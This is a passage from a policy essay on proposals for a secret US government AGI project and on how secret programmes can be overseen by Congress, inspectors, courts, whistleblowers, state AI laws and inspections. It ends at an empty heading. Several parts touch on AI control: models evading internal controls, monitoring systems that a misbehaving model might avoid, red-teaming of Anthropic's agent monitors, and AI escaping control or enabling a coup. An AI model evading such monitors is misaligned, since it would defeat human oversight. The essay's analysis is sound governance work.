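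His proposed remedy involves a great deal of secrecy. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be as well guarded as military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave and access only to the information they needed for their work. But he did not want to hide the project from Congress, as Roosevelt's officials had hidden the atomic bomb project, and suggested that the Senate confirm its leaders. Hiding it would be difficult anyway, because the government could not hide trillions of dollars in a budget as the War Department hid the cost of the bomb.

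Aschenbrenner also thought secrecy would make AI safer. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to solve safety problems, while a lead of a month or two would not. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. But his plan would not force a project to use its lead to work on safety, and the United States did not slow down when it learned that it was far ahead of Germany, and later of the Soviet Union.

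He accepted that tight security might slow research by perhaps 10 per cent, and thought this much better than losing everything to spies. That is a sensible way to weigh the loss of speed, but it leaves out Kantrowitz's worry that nobody outside the project could catch its mistakes.

The 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that even at a guarded site, Chinese-made parts could bring hidden means of spying or sabotage into the data centres. Replacing those supply chains would take years, and most of the chip-making is in Taiwan. The report still favours going ahead, with precautions that would involve hard trade-offs.

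### What the congressional commission asked for

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the two countries' relations, made a similar proposal in November 2024. The first item in its *Recommendations* was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission suggested that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX rating", which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue.

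The recommendation does not mention secrecy. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the commission had left the details to the executive branch, and he compared the plan to the Apollo programme as well as the Manhattan Project. The commission asked for money and urgency, and secrecy would depend on who ran the programme.

Kuiken's reason for urgency deserves some suspicion because no evidence could count against it. He said Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. The first Soviet atomic bomb showed that such surprises do happen, but anyone who makes this assumption can dismiss a reassuring report by saying that the agencies missed something. The Air Force could have defended its missile estimates in the same way. Asked whether humans might lose control of AGI,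 Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such a project would put the United States in more danger. An open US attempt to build superintelligence first would endanger China along with everyone else if the United States lost control of the system, and might leave China at America's mercy if it kept control. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project before it finished, whichever outcome it expected.

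China could start by spying, then secretly tamper with a model's training to make the model worse. After that it could openly attack data centres or their power supply with computer viruses, and finally with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

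Another proposal would open data centres to inspection by rival states, whereas Aschenbrenner would seal them. Each side could then see that the other's data centres were running ordinary commercial services, and would not attack out of fear. Under secrecy, a rumour of a hidden project could provoke an attack that the facts would not justify.

The balance might not last. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to observe the project and damage it. Security officers seem unlikely to aim for that level.

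History also suggests that sabotage is less certain than Hendrycks and colleagues believe. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies, but he copied the bomb instead of attacking the factories, and the United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years. Other countries' nuclear programs were sabotaged. The Allies repeatedly attacked Germany's supply of heavy water, and the Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Stalin had no easy way to reach the factories at Oak Ridge, whereas a hacker can work from another continent. Sabotage is a serious risk for an AI project, but a government could not count on it to stop a rival.

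Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Manhattan Project as an example of caution, but they rely on the three-in-a-million limit from Pearl Buck's disputed article.

### Who would control it?

Aschenbrenner's second argument was that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government. Elected governments have courts, constitutions and generals who can refuse illegal orders. He wrote that the arrangements AI companies invented to restrain themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested".

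Gibbons agrees that AI companies give individuals too much power, and compares their chief executives to the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is awkward for supporters of a state project, because there the government itself has concentrated power in one person.

A small group that wants to seize power usually needs the help of many soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse or warn somebody. Advanced AI could do much of their work and might not refuse. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner noted that a chief executive attempting a coup would not need the company's staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same is true of a president, a general or the head of a secret project. His argument for moving AI into government relies on people being able to refuse orders, but AI could make those people unnecessary.

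Secrecy would add to the danger because only a few people in a compartmented project might know what instructions the most powerful systems had received, so a plot would have fewer possible witnesses. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the hazards of an American national project. They rate its risk of misuse by terrorists as low, but its risks of war, of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad political order as high. These ratings are judgements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work.

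In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, once the Pentagon's chief AI officer, support a large national programme but not a secret one. They argue that secret, military and centralised work is the surest way to make the public distrust AI. They compare it to nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust partly because people associated it with weapons. They do not mention that the Atomic Energy Commission also gave people good reasons for distrust.

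Chessen and Martell would rather copy Apollo than the Manhattan Project. Apollo was a public programme under civilian control, and it cost about the same share of national income, roughly 0.4 per cent a year. Their version would fund safety research, energy, education and several different approaches to AI. They think countries gain more from using AI widely than from inventing it first, and that knowledge of it has already spread too far to keep secret. They also doubt that the United States would win a race that depended only on construction, because China has been adding electricity supply five times as fast.

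Apollo is slightly too favorable a comparison for a secret AI project. It was also a race against a rival, with a deadline, and three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. But the accident was public, and Congress could question the people responsible.

### Which safeguards would survive classification?

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven features that would make a government AGI project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should take over AGI development. She does not assess how well each feature would work under secrecy, and some would work much better than others.

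The first proposal is a set of ways to get bad news to the people in charge, all of which would work within a secret project. Technical staff would report at fixed intervals, after each large increase in the computing power behind a model, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. Emergency reports could go through a system like CRITIC, which sends urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

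Dissent would be harder to protect. Joseph Rotblat was allowed to leave Los Alamos but not to tell his colleagues why. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a panel of three experts to hear each complaint, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, and a stand-in to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. In a small compartmented team, though, colleagues could probably guess who had complained. She would also legally protect staff who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. But if they could speak only to cleared officials, a project's leaders might hear every complaint before anyone independent did.

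The second feature is an emergency pause, which any member of the technical staff could trigger by telling one designated person to stop a model's training. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Toyota uses a similar rule on its production lines. Before each major stage, the developers would also have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk was below a set limit. War footing might prevent these measures from working, though classification would not. An engineer who believed that China was a few weeks behind would need unusual courage to stop the work, and security officers might suspect sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could misuse the power to pause, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request one.

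The most important proposal is for Congress to give a board of civilian experts the power to forbid the training of a larger model or a risky use of an existing one. The scientists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 had no such power. Neither does the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants, because the Energy Department can reject its recommendations. That board does show, however, that independent experts can inspect secret work. If the president could refuse or withdraw members' security clearances, he could in effect choose the new board, so the law would have to guarantee them access. Hastings-Woodhouse wants them to have as much access as the contractors on site.

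Her fourth feature combines internal audit with a separate team to monitor risk. The auditors could work under a special inspector general, an official with legal power to demand records. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a redacted version. For a secret AGI project, the public versions would probably be very short.

The risk team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every major stage, and would have no part in deciding whether to continue. A secret project could still have this separation, which the atomic bomb project lacked when its own designers checked whether the bomb could ignite the air. But Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody has a reliable method for estimating such probabilities and that experts disagree enormously. If the estimates are partly guesswork, they need outside criticism even more, and classification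 would prevent most of it.

The fifth feature is an office to study rivals' progress and plan for crises, including a theft of weights and a coup within the project. It would be separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the alarm in January 2025 over R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends. Intelligence work is already secret, so the office could do its job under classification, but its findings might not reach the people who need them, as happened to Ellsberg's colleagues at RAND. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the safety board out of strategy as far as possible, but the best argument for taking a risk would often be an intelligence report, and a board that could not examine the report would find it hard to reject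 the risk.

A project to develop ways of checking international agreements on AI is the part of these proposals most likely to stay open. It would be separate from the main project, with lighter security rules, and foreign scientists could take part. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to measure nuclear explosions.

Secrecy would probably weaken limits on automated research the most. AI systems may soon do much of the work of improving AI, and the board would decide how much they could do and how fast. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if research went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A project with 100 reviewers would then need 3,000, all with clearances. Other AI systems could do some of the reviewing, but somebody would have to check those systems. A secret project would be under pressure to review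 less at the time when its systems were changing fastest.

She admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems far more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to stop and wait. She thinks it should do so, but a programme that Congress had set up for "racing to" AGI might not accept the delay.

### Could Congress make AI research "born secret"?

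The government would not need a new law to keep its own project secret, because it can already classify information it owns or controls. Controlling researchers outside the project would be much harder. The "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI. Mark and Scher suggest a similar law that would let agencies classify AI research even if the government had not paid for it. They think Congress would have to grant this power, since courts are wary of agencies that claim major new powers under old laws.

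The larger obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An order not to publish research would be a "prior restraint", a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and works, but not the model's weights. It protects academic research and probably company research too, though perhaps less strongly. The courts have not settled how far software counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence before he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A district court sided with him in 1996,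 but the case ended without a Supreme Court ruling.

If Mark and Scher are right, the law would make it easier to block the release of a dangerous model than the publication of a paper. That is reasonable, because anyone with enough computers can run a model, while building one from a paper takes money and skill. But it would leave research methods less protected, and those were the secrets Aschenbrenner's plan most sought to protect early on.

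A government lawyer would also struggle to show that the harm was "immediate". Someone who read about a new training method might need a huge data centre and many months to do any harm with it. The judge in the Progressive case did block an article on the hydrogen bomb, which is also very hard to build, but no higher court approved his reasoning. Also, nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb would do, whereas experts disagree about whether advanced AI would escape human control.

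Even a law that courts upheld might have little effect on the leading companies, which Aschenbrenner says had mostly stopped publishing their advances by 2024. It would most affect universities and independent researchers, who are the most likely to find mistakes in the companies' work.

### What governments had taken over by late 2026

The American government had not taken over any leading AI company by early December 2026, but it had become more involved in the industry as a customer, reviewer and investor. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government. Most of the money invested went into a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, but was worried about the legal issues.

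In June he also said his team would look into having the AI companies give the public an ownership stake (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest ones as a one-time tax. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He worried that a few very rich men controlled a dangerous technology, so support for nationalisation does not come only from people who want to beat China.

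Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun gradually, through shares, contracts, export controls and security vetoes. He sees similar moves in India, Europe, the Gulf states and China. "Nationalisation" seems too strong a word for a small shareholding, which may give a government no control over research. It fits better when officials can stop a company from selling its product, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June.

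Sam Altman of OpenAI said in March that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Aschenbrenner was right that the US government would step in. The companies have not merged, and their researchers have not moved to a guarded site, but his deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not yet passed.

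The arguments for an American project include no evidence that any country already has a secret one. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese leaders had probably not yet grasped how important AGI would be. Kuiken asked his colleagues to assume that China would surprise them. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several "AI Manhattan Projects" were under way, but they meant projects financed by large companies.

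A secret project could exist without public evidence of it. Biopreparat operated for more than 15 years before a senior defector revealed its scale. But a government that treated the lack of evidence as a reason to believe in a secret project would be repeating the mistake of the missile gap. Satellites can easily spot the enormous data centres that a project like Aschenbrenner's would need, but they cannot show what the computers inside are doing, or whether a state is secretly adapting a model that a company has already built. The Pentagon's plan to train copies of commercial models on classified data would involve this kind of smaller-scale adaptation.

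## How secret programmes can be checked

If a government built advanced AI in secret, its citizens could not check the work. They would have to rely on the few people allowed to examine it, such as legislators, inspectors and judges. These people are useful only if they understand what they see, learn of problems in time, and have the power to stop them. The main American oversight channels differ a good deal on these points.

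| Channel | Who sees the secret | What they can stop | When they learn of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees of Congress | Members and some cleared staff | Future funding, but seldom a programme already running | When the agency briefs them, or after an inquiry |
| Inspectors general | Investigators attached to the agency | Nothing directly | Soon after a complaint, or in a later audit |
| Technical reviewers | Cleared experts whom officials invite | Usually nothing | When somebody asks them to look |
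| FOIA and declassification | Anyone, once officials release the records | Nothing directly | Often after years or decades |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who already know | Nothing directly | Often at once |
| Courts | Sometimes a judge, in private | A programme or practice, by order | After somebody sues |

### Legislators and inspectors with clearances

For three decades after the Second World War, Congress mostly left oversight of secret agencies to a few senior members, who did not ask many questions. In January 1975, after press reports that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Senate appointed a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, that the FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups, and that the NSA and its predecessor had collected Americans' international telegrams for thirty years.

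The Church Committee's first public hearings were about 11 grams or so of shellfish toxin that someone at the CIA had kept even though President Nixon had extended his ban on biological weapons to toxins in February 1970. The agency found the toxin in a storeroom in 1975, as the investigations were getting under way. Nixon's order was public, but for five years nobody outside the CIA had checked whether the agency had obeyed it.

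The Senate and the House then set up permanent intelligence committees, in 1976 and 1977. By law, agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed", although the president can limit briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. The committees can question officials in private and cut a programme's budget.

Members of oversight committees may still be unable to judge what they hear. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans. He wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme, because the rules forbade him to consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the public learned of the programme from the New York Times more than two years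 later. A senator briefed alone on a secret AI model would find it even harder to judge, since even its makers cannot fully explain how it works.

The committees also learn about secret programmes late. The CIA began its harshest interrogations of terrorism suspects in August 2002 but did not brief the full Senate committee until September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush announced the programme to the public. The committee's staff later spent five years reviewing some six million pages of CIA records and produced the most thorough public account of a secret programme since the Church committee's, but by then the interrogations had long since ended.

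From 1978 onwards, Congress placed inspectors general inside most large departments to audit spending and investigate abuse. They report to both Congress and the head of the department. They can usually demand any file, but they can only recommend changes. The secretary of defence may block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

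An inspector general's independence depends partly on the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

### Engineers who warned about nuclear weapons

Technical reviewers can recognise faults that a senator would miss. Specialists with security clearance have found serious dangers in secret weapons, but officials have not always acted on their warnings.

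In November 1974 Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, warned the government that some weapons carried by bombers might not be safe in a crash or fire. The Air Force kept such weapons on planes that were fuelled and ready to take off. Sandia's engineers, led by Bob Peurifoy, pressed for modern safety devices for years, as Eric Schlosser recounts in his history *Command and Control* (2013). Commanders objected to the cost and did not want to take the weapons out of service.

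In June 1990 Cheney, then secretary of defence, finally removed one type of nuclear missile from the waiting bombers. By then the directors of the weapons laboratories had told Congress about the danger, and the Washington Post had reported it. That December, a panel of three physicists appointed by the House Armed Services Committee published an unclassified report calling for stronger safety standards.

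The Air Force already had the right information, and the people who could act on it were cleared to read it. Secrecy mattered because it spared them public pressure for nearly 16 years. Congress and the press could discuss the danger in 1990 without revealing how to build a bomb, so they could probably have discussed it much earlier.

### The bomber crash that taught judges to look away

Courts are potentially the strongest of these channels because they can order a government to stop. But American judges have often declined to use that power when officials say a case involves military secrets, relying on a rule from the Supreme Court's 1953 decision in *United States v. Reynolds*.

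On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, after an engine caught fire. Nine of the thirteen people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew's statements.

The secretary of the Air Force refused to hand over the documents. The service's chief lawyer swore that it could not do so "without seriously hampering national security, flying safety" and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge then proposed that he alone read the documents and decide whether they contained secrets. When the government refused that too, he treated the negligence as proved and awarded the widows a total of $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him.

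The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges must decide for themselves whether a claim of secrecy is justified, but must do so without exposing the secret. If the circumstances show a reasonable danger that the evidence contains military secrets, a judge should not insist on seeing it, even alone. The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the harder the judge should press the government to justify its claim, but no need is great enough to force the release of a real military secret. The government had offered to let the surviving crew members testify, and the court thought the widows should have accepted. They settled for $170,000 without seeing the report.

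Judith Loether was seven weeks old when her father, Albert Palya, died in the crash. In 2000 she found the declassified accident report through a website that sold such documents. The report mentioned secret equipment on board but did not explain how it worked. It did show that the Air Force had not fitted the heat shields that its own orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires. Investigators had concluded that this made the plane unsafe to fly. They also found that the crew had made mistakes and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape.

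The families accused the government of fraud and asked the courts to reopen the case, but they lost. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that the 1950 claim could reasonably have meant that the report might reveal details of the B-29 itself as well as the equipment. Officials in the early Cold War were certainly cautious about such details, but the Soviet Union had captured B-29s in 1944 and was already flying a copy, so it would have learned very little from an account of missing heat shields.

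A better argument for keeping the report private was that accident investigators often promise witnesses confidentiality, because people who fear a lawsuit may hide their mistakes. An investigation can make later flights safer even if it stays secret. This justifies limiting who reads a report, but a judge reading it alone would have done little harm. Nobody independent checked the secrecy claim against the report until the widows' children were middle-aged.

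The government has since used the *Reynolds* rule to end whole lawsuits. The CIA seized Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, by mistake and held him in Afghanistan. He lost his lawsuit in 2007 because a court thought the case could not proceed without exposing secrets, although much of his story was public.

In 1974, Congress overrode President Ford's veto and amended the Freedom of Information Act so that judges could read classified documents in private and decide whether the secrecy was proper. Judges still usually defer to officials. Many classified records become public automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt some, and the rule does not cover restricted data. Disclosure this slow is more useful to historians than to people in danger. Even an urgent request can stall, as Protect Democracy's did when it asked about the White House's AI rules.

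### What happens to people who report a fault

Staff in a secret programme often know about a danger before overseers do. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees and contractors tell Congress about an "urgent concern", such as a serious deficiency in a secret activity. The employee files a complaint with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send the complaint to the intelligence committees.

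The most famous test of this law took twice as long as those limits allow. On 12 August 2019 a CIA officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and passed it on after 14 days. The acting director of national intelligence then withheld it on the advice of the Justice Department, and it did not reach the committees until 25 September. The committees knew to ask for it only because the inspector general had told them it existed, and Trump dismissed him the following April.

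People who complain also risk their careers. In 2002 three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member told the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on a failing data system called Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the NSA, helped the investigators, and their report largely supported the complaint. In 2010, after an inquiry into leaks to the press, prosecutors charged Drake with crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison. Their case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour.

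An engineer who loses a clearance can no longer do classified work, and usually loses the job too. Later rules forbid agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a proper complaint. But that motive is hard to prove, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that outsiders generally should not second-guess the merits of a clearance decision.

### What AI companies must report about their own use

Much of the most dangerous AI work may happen inside companies before any government classifies it. Companies use their newest models to write code, generate training data and improve the next model, and outsiders cannot test these models if they don't know the models exist.

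California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use only internally will evade their controls. Every quarter, they must send summaries of these internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

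*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's review of SB 53's first year, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials some means of checking their claims. The checking is the weaker part, because the law does not require anyone independent to examine an internal model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this gap but argues that companies have little incentive to mislead, since a false statement would leave a written record. That seems optimistic, because a record is useful only if someone later obtains the facts that contradict it.

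Charnock and his co-authors want companies to report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if the way they use them changes significantly. They would give priority to four facts:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it will do if it sees them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards are in place
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

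The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outside testers would get the details.

They concede that some disclosures could do harm. A description of the monitoring system might help a thief or a misbehaving model avoid it. If rivals learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, they could speed up, as the race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu would predict when companies are nearly level. Sending such information only to a regulator reduces both risks.

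There is some evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses a company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. The companies gave all of this access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

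Other states are copying California. According to Tam, in *United States*, New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and also requires confidential quarterly summaries, while Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

Military work mostly falls outside these rules. SB 53 excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and lets companies remove passages from their published documents to protect national security. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the Act covers only the hospitals' use. The Act provides no alternative checks for the uses it exempts, so soldiers and civilians near a battlefield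 depend on whatever rules each country's defence ministry has set for itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it but had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

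The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require a set amount of human oversight. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would use independent organisations to do the checking.

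An evaluator inside the company would answer three of the complaints about older forms of oversight, because she would see the model itself, understand it, and know about a problem before release. The SAFE AI Act would also give officials emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But most of the Act's other measures would not begin for 18 months.

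Some of the companies want something similar. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access" and compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes an earlier draft bill from the company that was more restrictive about who could act. Evaluators would have had 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but only a federal judge could have halted the model, and the Commerce Department was the only agency that could have sought to suspend its development or internal use. Requiring a judge would protect a company from the kind of ninety-minute order that Anthropic received in June, but it would also mean holding a court hearing during an emergency.

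An evaluator can also become too friendly with the company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, co-wrote a September paper that warned of this. She argues that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools to back them up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The Sandia engineers illustrate her point, since they were well-informed experts and were right, but had no power to ground a bomber.

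Government testing could also create new secrets. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that in 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory tests run by the Energy Department, some of them classified. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review by intelligence officials, designed with the companies under review, would be no more independent than the companies' own tests. That objection is slightly overstated, because the NSA may want to use a model but, unlike the companies, does not profit from selling one.

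None of the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act mentioned classified military systems when they announced its outline. The Act's evaluators would presumably test a model before the Pentagon received it, but it is unclear whether anyone independent would test it again after the Pentagon trained a copy on secret data.

### Inspections that hide part of what they inspect

States have a harder time checking each other, since an inspector from a rival country may also be a spy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, tries to solve this with a procedure called managed access. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The procedure works roughly as follows:

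1. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and the treaty's executive council can cancel the visit only by a three-quarters vote.
2. The state must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. They can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave.
3. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. The state can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, switch off computers, and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching them all.
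4. Inspectors who take samples can be limited to testing for the presence or absence of banned chemicals, so that they do not learn what else the site makes.
5. The inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of arriving in the country. If the state keeps them out of a room, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way.

By 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that a search that finds nothing will embarrass them, or that the other side will demand one in return. The convention's routine inspections have a much better record. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The last of these, in the United States, was destroyed in July 2023. But inspectors could not confirm the destruction of weapons that states had hidden. Syria kept using chemical weapons after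 it joined in 2013, and in 2018 somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, months after inspectors had certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack it. Suppose inspectors need to visit 80 per cent of a country's missile bases to be confident that it has no extra missiles, but a rival that knew the location of more than half the bases could destroy the force in a surprise attack. No number of visits would satisfy both sides, so they would not reach an agreement even if both preferred one to an arms race.

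Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Saddam Hussein's government had secretly destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons by the end of 1991, and more openness could have helped to prove it. But the inspectors also learned where his security forces and military sites were. The United States used the inspections to gather intelligence, and in December 1998 it bombed Iraq. Saddam obstructed the inspectors partly because he feared this exposure, but he also had other reasons, including a wish to keep Iran unsure whether he still had banned weapons.

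Technology can sometimes ease the conflict between secrecy and inspection. Under a 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors waited outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk that still made a permitted long-range missile. They could scan a section of a sealed container as it left the plant. Because the banned missile was a different size, the scan could show that the container did not hold one without the inspectors taking anything apart. A scan like this could not have settled the dispute over Russia's closed biological sites.

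AI looks more like biology in this respect. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology's military uses resemble its civilian ones and it is spread throughout the economy, because inspectors must then look almost everywhere. The same data centre can run a customer service model in the morning and a military one in the afternoon. Inspectors might detect an undeclared training project by counting chips and measuring electricity use, which would not require copying a model. To learn what the project was for, they would probably have to examine the training data or the model itself, which a state would most want to protect. Counting chips is useful only while advanced AI needs many thousands of them, and Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

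### A telephone line to Beijing

Rivals that cannot agree on inspections can still warn each other about accidents. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a "bilateral communication channel" with China for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

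Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that, before the summit, negotiators had discussed a system with two main uses. Either side could use it to warn the other about an AI that had escaped control anywhere in the world, or to explain that what looked like an attack by one of its autonomous systems was not one. The second use could be very valuable, because software might retaliate before any human understood what had happened.

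EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No alert sent through it appears to have become public. The channel may not be running yet, neither country may have used it, or both may have kept its use secret.

Older lines of communication between China and the United States have a poor record. Beijing suspended military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two sides agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023 but did not use them much, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.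 China has tended to treat such contacts as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when the other side most needs an answer.

A hotline also cannot convey what a government doesn't know or won't admit. The Soviet Union had a direct line to Washington from 1963, but in 1986 the first clear warning of Chernobyl in the West came from radiation detectors at a Swedish power plant. Later that year governments agreed on a treaty that requires prompt notice of reactor accidents that could affect other countries, but leaves reports of accidents with nuclear weapons to each state's discretion. The AI channel would have the same gap if either side treated its military systems as too secret to mention.

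### One fault, followed through each channel

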